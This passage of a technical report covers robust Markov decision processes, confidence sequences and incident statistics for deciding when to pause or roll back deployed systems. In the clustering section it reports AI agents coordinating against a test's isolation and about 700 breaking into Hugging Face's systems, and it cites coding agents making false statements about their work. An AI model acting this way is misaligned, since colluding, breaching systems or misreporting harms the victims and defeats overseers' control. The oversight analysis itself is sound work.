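The upper end rises by about a quarter with a good choice of method. Equal weighting does worse because it covers all rates from 0 to 100%, most of which are implausibly high for rare incidents. An operator who knows roughly what rate to expect can choose a better weighting, but must do so before looking at the data.

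If an operator holds only a few planned reviews, dividing the budget among them is simpler and about as good. With Lindon and Kallus's formula and an observed rate of 0.7%, the upper end of the range drops below 1.38% after 16 incidents in about 2,300 periods. A range meant for a single look reaches that point after eight incidents in about 1,140 periods, so being able to look at any time requires about twice as much data in this case.

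### Where the 50-fold saving comes from

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 combinations of range and sampling method on standard MDP models. Each combination could choose actions and simulate the system from its starting state, and had to estimate, to a set precision, the chance of reaching a goal. They ran each test ten times. The score in the table is the number of samples a combination needed relative to the best combination on each model, averaged over the models.

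| Method | Relative number of samples |
|---|---|
| New test that bounds the value directly | 1.3 |
| Beta mixture | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson, slowly shrinking shares, updated continually | 2.1 |
| Clopper-Pearson, slowly shrinking shares, separate rounds | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding, slowly shrinking shares, separate rounds | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding, halved shares, separate rounds | 22 |
| Ashok and colleagues' method, corrected | 50 |

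The reported 50-fold saving comes from the last row, which compares the old method with whichever method was best on each model. With the new test alone, the saving is about 38-fold. The new test ran out of time on one model, and excluding that model, its score is 1.1.

Much of the reduction in samples comes from better scheduling. The number of samples fell by a factor of three when the program kept Hoeffding's ranges but replaced halved shares with slowly shrinking ones and used a matching schedule of rounds. Updating the ranges continually helped further, because the program could focus its sampling on the states that mattered.

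The new test reduces the data needed in a different way, by directly checking which average values of the next state are compatible with the record, without computing a separate range for each transition. On single distributions, it was sometimes more precise than a Clopper-Pearson range valid at only one time, even though the test is valid at all times.

The order of the methods is probably a better guide for an operator than the size of the gaps between them. An operator should not expect a 50-fold saving, because these programs could restart a simulated system any number of times and the baseline was a particularly wasteful method.

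### Software releases at Netflix

Companies with a lot of traffic already use sequential tests to control software releases. In a canary test, engineers randomly assign a small share of users to either the new version or a copy of the old one, and compare the two. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix used to repeat tests designed to be run only once during these trials to catch faults early, which caused false alarms.

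Netflix counts events such as playback errors and successful play starts, which an app reports each time a title begins to play. Raw counts are hard to interpret because traffic changes by the hour. Lindon and Malek avoid this problem by ignoring when events arrive and looking only at which version produced each one. If both versions are equally reliable and have equal numbers of users, the next error is equally likely to come from either, at any time of day. The question becomes whether a coin is fair. With equal weighting, the score after $n$ errors, $k$ of them from the new version, is

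$$\frac{2^{n}}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

Twenty errors from the new version and five from the old one give a score of about 24, which is enough to stop at the 5% level. If the errors were checked only once, after 25 had arrived, 18 from the new version and 7 from the old one would be enough.

In 10,000 simulated trials with no real difference, a single-look test applied repeatedly produced 654 false alarms, and the sequential test produced 37. The 5% level allows 500, so the sequential test was far stricter than necessary for records of that length.

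In one real trial, the test took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The engineers stopped the trial before the new version reached everyone.

Lindon and colleagues use a different test, which compares the whole distribution of a measurement, because a few very long delays can drive users away even if the average hardly changes. The test took about 65 seconds to detect slower starts and about 11 seconds to detect a drop in successful play starts. They estimate that the earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

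A test that can only raise an alarm would run forever on a good release, so the paper's second stopping rule accepts the new version once the range for the difference is within a tolerance chosen by the developer. By the paper's formula, a tolerance of two percentage points at 95% confidence can require up to about 330,000 observations per version.

Delayed failures need more care. Software that leaks memory may run for hours before it crashes, and a new version may fail sooner without failing more often. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) compares how many devices would have crashed so far if all had run one version with how many would have crashed if all had run the other. In simulations, the paper's 95% ranges contained the true difference at all times in 99% of 200 random assignments. The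 comparison covers only crashes so far, and a version that looks better early can turn out worse later.

These fast results depend on heavy traffic. If a new version doubles the error rate, the coin test needs about 90 errors to detect the change, roughly 60 from the new version and 30 from the old. A large streaming service may log that many in a moment, but an operator with one incident a month would wait seven and a half years.

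Some operators accept a cruder rule for rollbacks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes one for machine-learning models that restores the old model whenever the new one's measured accuracy falls short by a set margin. The paper includes the caveat that repeated checks raise the number of false rollbacks, and gives a confidence sequence as one calibrated alternative. The cruder rule is reasonable if rolling back causes little disruption and is easy to undo. Repeated checks are more dangerous when a lucky streak can *release* a system, because a mistake then leads to more incidents.

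### From an incident to a decision

With confidence sequences, the operator can run the whole procedure as a loop:

1. Record the state, the action and what happened next.
2. Update the ranges for that state and action.
3. Solve the interval MDP with the new ranges.
4. Take the robust action until the next review, and return to step 1.

Kueffner and colleagues divide the error budget among states and actions and give each one its own confidence sequence, so the operator can update one range without changing the others. The guarantee holds even if the operator chooses actions based on earlier results, as long as the probabilities in each state stay the same.

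The next table applies Lindon and Kallus's formula to the running example. It assumes an observed rate of 0.7%, takes the other ranges as given, and uses a record from copies that keep running through warnings.

| Warning periods | Incidents | Upper end | Robust action on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 3 | 2.6% | Roll back |
| 860 | 6 | 1.9% | Roll back |
| 1,710 | 12 | 1.5% | Roll back |
| 2,300 | 16 | 1.37% | Continue |

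The threshold changes too, because the same record also narrows the range for recovery. If the system recovers in 30% of warning periods, the threshold rises to about 1.49% and the policy switches after 15 incidents instead of 16. The gain is small because the two ranges share the error budget.

If the rate is constant, the operator may keep the lowest upper end and the highest lower end found so far. The range then never widens, and a later incident cannot reverse a verdict. If the lower end rises above the upper end, the rate has probably changed. Lindon and Malek saw this happen with sign-up rates on a website. Detecting such changes quickly is a separate problem.

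The incident record should restart with each new version, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating monitoring thresholds after major changes as well as on a regular schedule. Each new version should also get its own share of the total error probability the operator allows. If an operator tests ten bad versions in a row and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which monitors online posts for signs of AI's effects on society, handles the same problem by using a schedule that sets a separate error level for each successive test.

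### When a pause stops the learning

The loop can get stuck at step 4. If an operator rolls back on every warning, they get no new data on what follows a warning, so the range of 0.5% to 2.5% that led to the rollback doesn't change, and neither does the policy. The confidence sequence remains valid during a pause, but it stops narrowing.

As a result, an operator who wrongly trusts a bad system discovers the mistake, because they keep running it and see more incidents, but one who wrongly distrusts a good system stops it and learns nothing more about it. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

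Suppose the operator in the one-state example, where the break-even rate was 1%, requires 299 clean periods and abandons the system at the first incident. A system with a true rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of an incident in that time, so the operator would abandon nearly half of such systems even though they are five times safer than they need to be.

Running the system on a small scale keeps the record growing, and its main advantage is that less harm occurs before the operator can react. Suppose the rate is 2.5% and reports take four periods to arrive. A thousand copies in the warning state would cause about 100 incidents in that time, while fifty would cause about five. Running fewer copies doesn't reduce the number of incidents needed for a verdict, which depends on the true rate and the threshold.

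The trial can be slow. At the midpoints of the ranges, the running example spends about a quarter of its periods in warning, so collecting 2,300 warning periods takes about 9,200 periods in total. With weekly reviews, that would take about nine weeks with a thousand copies and three and a half years with fifty. The users in the trial also bear the harm on behalf of everyone else, and the result applies to others only if they use the system in similar ways.

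An operator can restrict a system without stopping it completely and still learn from it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes responses that increase with the severity of the risk, including extra logging, human confirmation and blocking single actions. If a person must confirm each action, the operator can still count how many proposed actions would have caused an incident, though the count then depends partly on the reviewer's judgment.

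Testing away from real users avoids most of the harm and lets the operator produce warnings on demand. But test conditions differ from real ones. Lindon and colleagues consider it "challenging and perhaps impossible" to replicate the production environment fully, and some faults appear only under real traffic. An operator can allow for this by assuming a maximum ratio of the real rate to the test rate, though that ratio is a judgment the operator cannot check from the test. If the real rate could be up to twice the test rate, the upper bound from the test has to be below 0.69% instead of 1.38%, which takes 434 clean periods instead of 217 in a test of fixed length.

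Collecting data from other operators or earlier versions takes little effort and causes no new harm. The data help only if the other system's incident rate is the same as this system's or related to it in a known way. They may also understate the rate, because operators who had early incidents may have stopped and contributed short records or none. They are most useful for ruling out extreme rates, which may be enough to justify a trial.

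An operator who uses maximin has no reason to give anything up in order to learn, because learning does not raise the worst-case value. They will accept a trial only if it is worthwhile even when the incident rate is at the top of its range, as it is for the supervised trial described earlier.

That trial earns 4 per period and loses 100 per incident, so the operator may never want to end supervision in the warning state. At an incident rate of 0.7%, a warning period earns 3.3 on average with supervision and only 3.0 without it. Removing supervision is better only if the rate is below about 0.67%, half the maximin threshold for running the system unsupervised through warnings.

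## Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) argue in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planning only against a hostile opponent can be too cautious. Their example is a drone, whose flight plan has no effect on the wind. In the running example, an operator who uses maximin rolls back on every warning, because incidents and warnings might both be as frequent, and recoveries as rare, as their ranges allow. Each of these values is possible on its own, but a list of ranges doesn't show whether they can all occur together.

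### What rectangularity allows

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the opponent can choose the probabilities in one state without regard to those in any other. The name comes from geometry, since in a rectangle every allowed width goes with every allowed height. The assumption has two main forms:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s}$$

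In the (s,a)-rectangular form on the left, the opponent chooses probabilities separately for every state and action. Every interval MDP has this form. In the s-rectangular form on the right, the opponent chooses separately only for each state, so the probabilities for two actions in the same state may depend on each other. For instance, if exactly one of two software patches is faulty, an s-rectangular set lets the opponent make either patch faulty but not both.

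Grand-Clément gives a test for the s-rectangular form. The set of models that the operator regards as possible is s-rectangular if combining any one model's probabilities in some states with another's in the remaining states always gives a model in the set.

Failing this test does not necessarily make the worst case too pessimistic. Suppose a single cause, such as heavy traffic, makes incidents and warnings more frequent and recoveries rarer. All the probabilities then move together, so most combinations in the table of ranges are impossible. But the worst combination can still occur when traffic is heaviest, so the guaranteed value remains 20.9.

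The worst case is too pessimistic when one rate can be high only if another is low. Suppose a long incident log shows an overall incident rate of 0.6% per period but doesn't record whether a warning was showing. The system spends a quarter of its periods in warning, so an incident rate of 0.5% in normal periods implies 0.9% in warning periods, and a rate of 0.1% in normal periods implies 2.1% in warning periods. To isolate this effect, the next table keeps the chance of a warning at 10% and the chance of recovery at 30%.

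| Policy and assumption | Worst case from normal | Worst case from warning |
|---|---|---|
| Always continue, rates chosen separately | 18.6 | −15.4 |
| Always continue, rates consistent with the log | 40.2 | 6.6 |
| Roll back on a warning, either assumption | 25.7 | 0 |

The robust policy rolls back on a warning if the rates can vary separately, but continues if they must fit the log. The operator has learned something about how the rates combine, but nothing new about either rate alone.

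The log also makes the calculation harder. The worst model depends on the starting state, since it puts the high rate in whichever state the deployment starts in. If a quarter of deployments start in warning, the weighted average of the two worst cases (40.2 from normal and 6.6 from warning) is 31.8, but no single model produces that result, and the worst single model gives 38.0.

Value iteration handles each state separately, so it can't respect a link between states. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set, together with all weighted averages of its members, is s-rectangular. Methods that keep links between states therefore need an extra restriction or a different algorithm.

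### Factor models

Probabilities in different states often depend on each other because they share causes. Goyal and Grand-Clement model this with factors, which are uncertain patterns of next states. The probabilities for each state and action are a known mixture of these patterns:

$$P_{sa}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}^{i}\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is factor $i$, and the weights $u_{sa}^{i}$ are known and sum to 1. The opponent chooses each factor independently from that factor's own set.

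Suppose a vehicle has an incident rate of 0.1% on open roads and somewhere between 0.5% and 4% in work zones. If work zones make up 10% of its driving in the normal state and 60% in the warning state, its overall rate is 0.14–0.49% in the normal state and 0.34–2.44% in the warning state, and both ranges depend on the same unknown work-zone rate.

This doesn't make the worst case milder, because both rates reach their upper limits together. Grand-Clément shows that the same holds for every factor model of this kind in which rewards do not depend on the next state. The opponent always does the most damage by making the least valuable next states more likely, so the same choice of factor is worst wherever the factor appears. The guaranteed value and the best policies are therefore the same as if the opponent could choose separately for every state and action.

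Goyal and Grand-Clement had reported that, in two numerical examples, their factor policy outperformed a robust policy from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and at the point estimates. Given the later result, the improvement must have come from comparing sets of different sizes. A factor model can still help an operator with little data, because records from every state help to estimate the same few patterns (eight in the hospital study), and better estimates give narrower ranges.

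If rewards depend on both the current and the next state, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with one factor, according to a proof that Grand-Clément found with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The running example avoids this difficulty because an incident causes a loss of 1,000 from either state, so the loss can be assigned to the incident alone. If the loss were larger after an ignored warning, the NP-hardness result could apply.

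### Limits on how much goes wrong

Another approach keeps the ranges but limits how many probabilities can be at their worst at once. Zhang, Steimle and Denton, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, use such a limit to plan when patients with type 2 diabetes should start each drug. They measure how far each probability moves as a share of the distance from its estimate to the end of its range, and set a budget that caps the total for each state. Changing the budget lets them trade average performance against worst-case performance. The uncertainty set stays rectangular, so value iteration still works.

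In the running example, a budget of 1 for each state raises the guaranteed value in the normal state from 20.9 to about 26. The operator still rolls back on a warning, because the opponent uses nearly the whole budget on the incident rate. The robust policy continues through warnings only if the budget is below about 0.4. A budget that small lets the opponent move the incident rate less than halfway to the end of its range. Nobody can observe the right budget directly, so the operator still has to rely on judgment to choose it.

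In "Lightning does not strike twice", Shie Mannor and colleagues instead limited the number of bad periods. The probabilities equal their point estimates except in at most $k$ periods, when the opponent may choose the worst values in their ranges. To compute the best policy, the operator includes the number of bad periods so far in the state.

In the running example, if the opponent has one bad period to use, the operator continues through warnings, and the guaranteed value in the normal state is about 39. If the opponent has two, the guaranteed value is about 36. In that case, the operator rolls back on a warning while both bad periods remain, but continues once the opponent has used one.

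The operator therefore has to know how many bad periods have occurred. Grand-Clément considers this an important limitation, because an operator normally sees only what happened and not how likely it was. A warning could come from a bad period or from ordinary bad luck. The model is more realistic if bad periods have a visible cause, such as a storm or a power cut.

Mannor and colleagues also developed a broader version, called k-rectangularity, for problems with a fixed number of periods. It allows other links between states, as long as the opponent's past choices leave at most $k$ different sets of future options. The enlarged model has at most $k$ times as many states, but some simple-looking sets need a very large $k$. The operator must again observe the opponent's past choices.

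### What can still be computed?

With no restrictions on the links, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which the system moves around a network and earns a reward only at its starting point. The worst case keeps the system away from that point for as long as possible, which means a round trip that visits every other point exactly once, if such a trip exists. An algorithm that found the worst case could therefore also decide whether a network has such a trip, which is known to be NP-hard.

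*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) examines how hard it is to decide whether some policy guarantees at least a given value. It covers rectangular sets described by linear limits, which include interval MDPs. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, a computer can find the exact worst case of a given policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It can also find the best policy in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. For s-rectangular sets, Pérez proved only that a computer can decide whether such a policy exists using a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly in a very long time.

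Nobody knows whether the best policy can also be found in polynomial time when the discount factor may be arbitrarily close to 1. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time method for that case would solve parity games, a type of two-player game on a network, in polynomial time too, which would settle a long-standing open question. Operators who accept a small numerical error can still use value iteration.

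| What the opponent may choose | Can the best policy be computed? | What the policy must know |
|---|---|---|
| Each state and action separately | Yes, efficiently for a fixed discount factor | Current state |
| Each state separately, convex set | Yes, to any chosen precision | Current state, and it may need to randomize |
| Shared factors, rewards independent of next state | Yes, as with separate choices | Current state |
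| Shared factors, other rewards | NP-hard even to evaluate one policy | Possibly the whole record |
| At most $k$ bad periods | Yes, with about $k$ times as many states | Current state and number of bad periods |
| Any convex set | NP-hard even to evaluate one policy | Possibly the whole record |

These hardness results concern large models. The incident-log example has one unknown number and four simple policies, so an operator can evaluate all four at a hundred values of that number almost instantly. For a small model with one or two strong links, this is often better than ignoring the links.

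### Fixed rates and changing rates

The incident log helped because the true rates stayed the same from period to period. If the opponent can choose a new model every period, it can use the 0.5% model whenever the system is in the normal state and the 2.1% model whenever it is in the warning state. Each choice fits the log's formula, but together they produce the pessimistic values of 18.6 and −15.4 again.

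Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the opponent sees the current state before choosing, links between states no longer matter, and the problem has the same value as its rectangular version. Rectangularity is therefore a natural assumption for an operator who believes that rates can change at any time in the worst possible way, but it can be too strict for one who believes they are fixed.

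The result differs if the opponent must choose before seeing the state. Suppose a system has two states and earns 1 each time it stays where it is. The opponent chooses the probability of going to each state next, and these probabilities must be the same from both states. If the opponent keeps the same probabilities every period, the system's value is at least about 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. An opponent who alternates between sending the system to one state and the other can make it move every period, so it earns nothing.

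Iyengar showed that fixed and changing probabilities give the same worst case over an infinite horizon if the sets are rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state. Over a limited number of periods, the two worst cases can differ because the worst probabilities may depend on how much time remains. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which they agree. With plain ranges, they agree if the next states always have the same order from worst to best, as in the running example, where an incident is always worst and normal is always best.

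Fixed probabilities also let the operator learn. In the earlier example with one good patch and one faulty one, say the good patch earns 10 per period and the faulty one nothing. An operator who always runs half the fleet on each earns 5 per period, worth 50 in total. But after one period the operator can see which patch works and switch the whole fleet to it. This policy is worth 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95, whichever patch is faulty. If the fault could move to the other patch at any time, the guaranteed value would fall back to 50.

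This example, simplified from one by Grand-Clément, depends on having only two possible models. If both patches might instead work half the time at random, there would be nothing to learn, and no policy could guarantee more than 50. An interval MDP always includes such in-between models, so learning can't raise its guaranteed value.

Learning can help even with in-between models if the set is not rectangular. In an example by Grand-Clément with two states, one shared factor and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores the record guarantees −3.3. Adjusting to where the system goes early on raises the guarantee to −2.7.

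### Choosing between policies that tie

Policies with the same worst case can perform very differently in other cases. Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible model and better in at least one. A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy strictly dominates it. They recommend choosing a best-effort policy from among those with the best worst case.

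In their example, a system earns nothing until it leaves its first state. It leaves with probability ξ under one action and 2ξ under the other, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, the system never leaves, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0, and ordinary robust value iteration could return either action. The second action is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 6.2 and the first action is worth 4.5.

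Pauses can create the same kind of tie. Suppose the operator in the running example can pause without loss after a warning, and each period of the pause has a 0% to 50% chance of returning the system to normal. In the worst case the pause never helps and is worth 0, the same as rolling back. In every other model the pause is worth more, because a system in the normal state has a positive value throughout the ranges, so the best-effort choice is to pause.

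Abate and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists for s-rectangular sets, and their algorithm takes little more computation than robust value iteration. It therefore makes sense to choose that policy whenever there is a tie. But a small change in payoffs can break an exact tie. If pausing meant a loss of even 1 per period, its worst case would be below 0 and the operator would have to roll back, however promising the repair was.

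Best-effort selection also does not change the main decision in the running example. Rolling back on a warning has a strictly better worst case than always continuing, so there is no tie to break. An operator who finds that policy too cautious has to change the ranges, the links between them or the decision rule.

### Does the range just hide the decision?

A critic might say that a robust threshold only reflects the choice of range. With six incidents in 860 warning periods, an operator who uses maximin continues through warnings at 95% confidence but rolls back at 99%, because the upper bound on the incident rate rises from just under the 1.38% line to about 1.7%. The data are the same in both cases, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 95% to 99%.

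People usually defend using the worst case by saying that it is at least an explicit choice. Anyone can read the upper end of a range and object to it, which is harder when an engineer just declares a system safe enough. A Bayesian prior is equally explicit, but a range requires people to agree on only two numbers instead of a whole distribution. A range works only if they fix the confidence level, and any budget, before they see the record.

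Later data can also contradict a range. If the rate in warning is at most 2.5%, a thousand new warning periods should produce at most 25 incidents on average, so 60 would show that the range was wrong or that the system had changed.

Data can also test combinations of rates. Rates of 0.5% in the normal state and 2.1% in the warning state would produce an overall rate of about 0.9% per period. If the true overall rate is 0.6%, a log of roughly 7,000 periods with about 42 incidents would probably be enough to rule out this combination with 95% confidence. This could be easier than narrowing the range for the warning state alone, because every period counts and nobody has to record the state. However, data cannot test the choice of confidence level or the decision to plan for the worst case.

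Operators can make the choice more visible by reporting how much uncertainty a decision can tolerate. If all the ranges in the running example shrink around their midpoints by the same proportion, the robust policy switches to continuing through warnings once the ranges are about 27% of their present width. A colleague who thinks the ranges should be half as wide can then see that narrowing them that much would not change the decision.

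## What if incidents cluster, go unreported, or the pause comes too late?

The ranges computed from counts assume that incidents occur independently, that the operator records all of them, and that the system stays the same throughout. The robust policy also assumes that a rollback takes effect as soon as the operator orders it. A longer record still helps when incidents are not independent, but it does not fix underreporting, changes to the system, or delayed rollbacks.

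### Incidents that cause more incidents

The law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organized a shared message board during a test that was meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An operator who recorded this as 700 incidents would get a very narrow range for the failure rate, even though the record contains little more than one independent event because the agents coordinated.

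Clustering widens the range for the expected number of incidents. With ten independent incidents, the 95% range is 4.8 to 18.4. If incidents always come in batches of five, those ten incidents are only two batches. The 95% range for the expected number of batches is then 0.24 to 7.2, or 1.2 to 36 incidents.

Clusters are usually less regular than this. The statistician Alan Hawkes proposed a model in 1971, now called a Hawkes or self-exciting process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones:

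$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\phi(t-t_i),\qquad n=\int_0^\infty\phi(u)\,du$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the incident rate at time $t$, μ is the background rate, and the $t_i$ are the times of past incidents. The function φ describes how much an incident adds to the rate and how quickly that increase fades. The branching ratio $n$ is the average number of further incidents that each incident directly triggers. If $n$ is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − $n$).

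Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) show in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* that the variance of the count over a long period is the average count divided by (1 − $n$)², where $n$ is the average number of further incidents each incident directly triggers. When incidents are independent, the variance equals the average. At $n$ = 0.5 it is four times as large, so ten incidents give as much information about the rate as 2.5 independent ones. A rough correction is to divide the count by four, compute the usual range, and multiply both ends by four. For ten incidents, this gives a range of 1.7 to 32.

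In the running example, an incident ends that deployment but can still trigger incidents in other copies, for instance if an attacker reuses a method that worked. With $n$ = 0.5, the 95% upper bound for six incidents in 860 warning periods rises from just under 1.38% to about 2.6%. To continue through warnings, an operator who uses maximin would need four times as much data at the same observed rate, or 24 incidents in 3,440 periods.

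The same relation gives an estimate of $n$. The operator counts incidents in successive windows of equal length and computes

$$n\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{average count}}{\text{variance of the counts}}}$$

The windows must be much longer than one incident's effect lasts, or the estimate of $n$ will be too low. Hardiman and Bouchaud tested the formula on simulated records with 4,500 windows of about 20 events each. Operators with only ten incidents can't estimate $n$ this way and have to assume an upper limit for it. Even with plenty of data, the estimate can depend on window length, as it did for price changes in S&P futures, where it approached 1 as the windows grew longer.

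Investigating the incidents may be more informative. According to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020), the branching ratio is also the fraction of events that earlier events triggered. If investigators trace five of ten incidents to earlier ones, $n$ is about 0.5. Public records rarely allow such tracing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may list related events separately.

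Clustering can also make it worthwhile to pause right after an incident. At $n$ = 0.5, each incident leads to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 further incident on average. If the service survives its incidents and loses 1,000 on each, pausing until the raised risk fades saves about 1,000. If the service earns 10 per period, a pause of up to about a hundred periods is worthwhile, ignoring discounting.

### Do an AI agent's errors predict its next ones?

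In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the work of AI coding agents. In 163 recorded sessions from five software projects, they marked two kinds of error, invalid actions and false statements about the project. In one session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong location. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code containing that step.

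One study fitted a Hawkes-type model, in which earlier errors can affect the chance of later ones, to 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The comparison model used the same information about the project, the AI model and the session's age, but ignored earlier errors. Including them raised the log-likelihood of the error times by 10.0, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. This is a modest gain, equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by about 1.2 per error. Earlier failures also improved predictions in a second dataset of 9,017 decisions by agents from 12 models.

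The evidence is still limited. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, and an earlier test on 26 sessions found a gain in timing with an interval that included zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They also note that clusters can arise without any triggering, for example because some tasks are harder than others. This hardly affects the width of the range, since a shared cause also makes counts more variable. It does affect whether a pause helps, because a pause prevents further incidents only if the cause goes away in the meantime.

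They then simulated a supervisor who switches a project between autonomous operation and human control. Human control costs more, but checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another. The supervisor chooses the rate of switching, ν, but not the exact moment. The average wait is then 1/ν, and the chance of switching within a time $h$ is $1-e^{-\nu h}$. A learned policy that used the timing of past incidents scored −93.6 when it started in autonomous operation. The same method without the timing scored −95.0, and never taking control scored −98.1.

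The human's share of time in control rose with the strength of the triggering, from 0.9% at half the standard strength to 46% at the standard strength and 74% at one and a half times that strength. The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much. Raising it from 25% below its standard value to 25% above reduced the human's share from 76% to 14%.

These numbers come from a simulator in which Yan and colleagues assumed how well checking works and that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately. The switching model is not meant for emergencies, which may need an instant override. An operator can still use recent history in an interval MDP by adding a "recent incident" state with its own ranges, but must then estimate those ranges from fewer periods.

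### Incidents that nobody reports

If the operator learns of only a share $s$ of all incidents, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by $s$. If $s$ is between 25% and 100%, the lower end of the range stays the same and the upper end quadruples. Six recorded incidents in 860 warning periods then give a range of 0.26% to 6.1% instead of 0.26% to 1.5%.

More data can't remove this factor of four. If the recorded rate settles at 0.7%, the true rate could still be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.8%. To continue through warnings under maximin, the operator would also have to show that at least 51% of incidents are recorded, because 0.7% divided by 0.51 is just under 1.38%.

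The share of incidents recorded can be low even if every step in the reporting process works fairly well. Someone has to notice the incident, recognize it as one, report it, and enter it correctly. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only 41% of incidents are recorded. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. An operator who relied on the monitors alone would have to multiply the monitored rate by at least 1.6, and by more if some incidents escaped both.

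The operator can estimate the share of incidents that get reported by planting test incidents and counting how many are reported. If 36 out of 40 are, the share is at least 78% with 95% confidence, and correcting for it raises the upper end of the incident rate's range by a factor of at most 1.3. This bound needs its own part of the error budget. Planted incidents may be easier to notice than real ones, though. The operator could instead review a random sample of periods in full and compute the range from those alone. This doesn't require knowing the share, but it takes a lot of reviewing when incidents are rare.

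It takes less work to estimate the total by comparing two lists of incidents. Suppose monitors catch 40 incidents, users report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitors caught two thirds of the incidents that users reported. If the lists are independent, the monitors also caught about two thirds of all incidents, so the total is about 60. But dramatic incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges aviation accident records from many countries, gives no such estimate because the lists it would compare are already among its sources.

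The problem is worse with public databases because the exposure is also unknown. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because a few of the later entries describe large numbers of users. Mengesha and colleagues use such databases only as a lower bound on harm, and they give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

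They also note that trends are less sensitive to reporting than levels are. If the share of incidents that get reported stays the same, it cancels out when the operator compares two periods. But the share can change. If the true rate doubles while the share falls from 80% to 40%, the recorded rate stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects in the AI Incident Database and suggests that the second is probably much stronger: public attention brings in more reports, while routine use makes single incidents less newsworthy.

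*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that its counts depend on who publishes, so a company that discloses more can look less safe. An operator who punishes teams for high counts creates the same problem internally. Reports can also surge after a serious accident, as a study cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found for voluntary reports in US aviation. Data from such a surge look much like data from incidents that trigger one another.

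### What the regulator did not see in the Cruise case

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met with the department the next day and showed a video that ended at the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. It suspended the permit on October 24 because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise told the press that it had shared the material proactively.

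Cruise also gave federal regulators an incomplete account. Its written crash report left out the dragging, and the company did not correct the omission in a later report, although it had given the agency the full video. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement in which Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024).

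The dragging did not change the number of crashes. The regulators did not know the severity, which affects the break-even rate rather than the incident rate. In the one-state example, raising the loss from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the break-even rate from 1% to 0.5%, so an accurate count could still lead to the wrong decision.

The omission also made Cruise's other reports less useful. If a regulator can no longer assume that a company reports most of its serious failures, it has no firm lower limit on the share reported, and so no firm upper limit on the incident rate. Under maximin, that justifies a pause even after a single crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension but let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver, so data kept accumulating at lower risk.

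### When a new version makes the old record inapplicable

Restarting the incident record with every new version is the safe rule, but it wastes data if the change is small. A simple bound shows how much can carry over. Let $d$ be the share of periods in which the new version behaves differently from the old one. Then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+d$$

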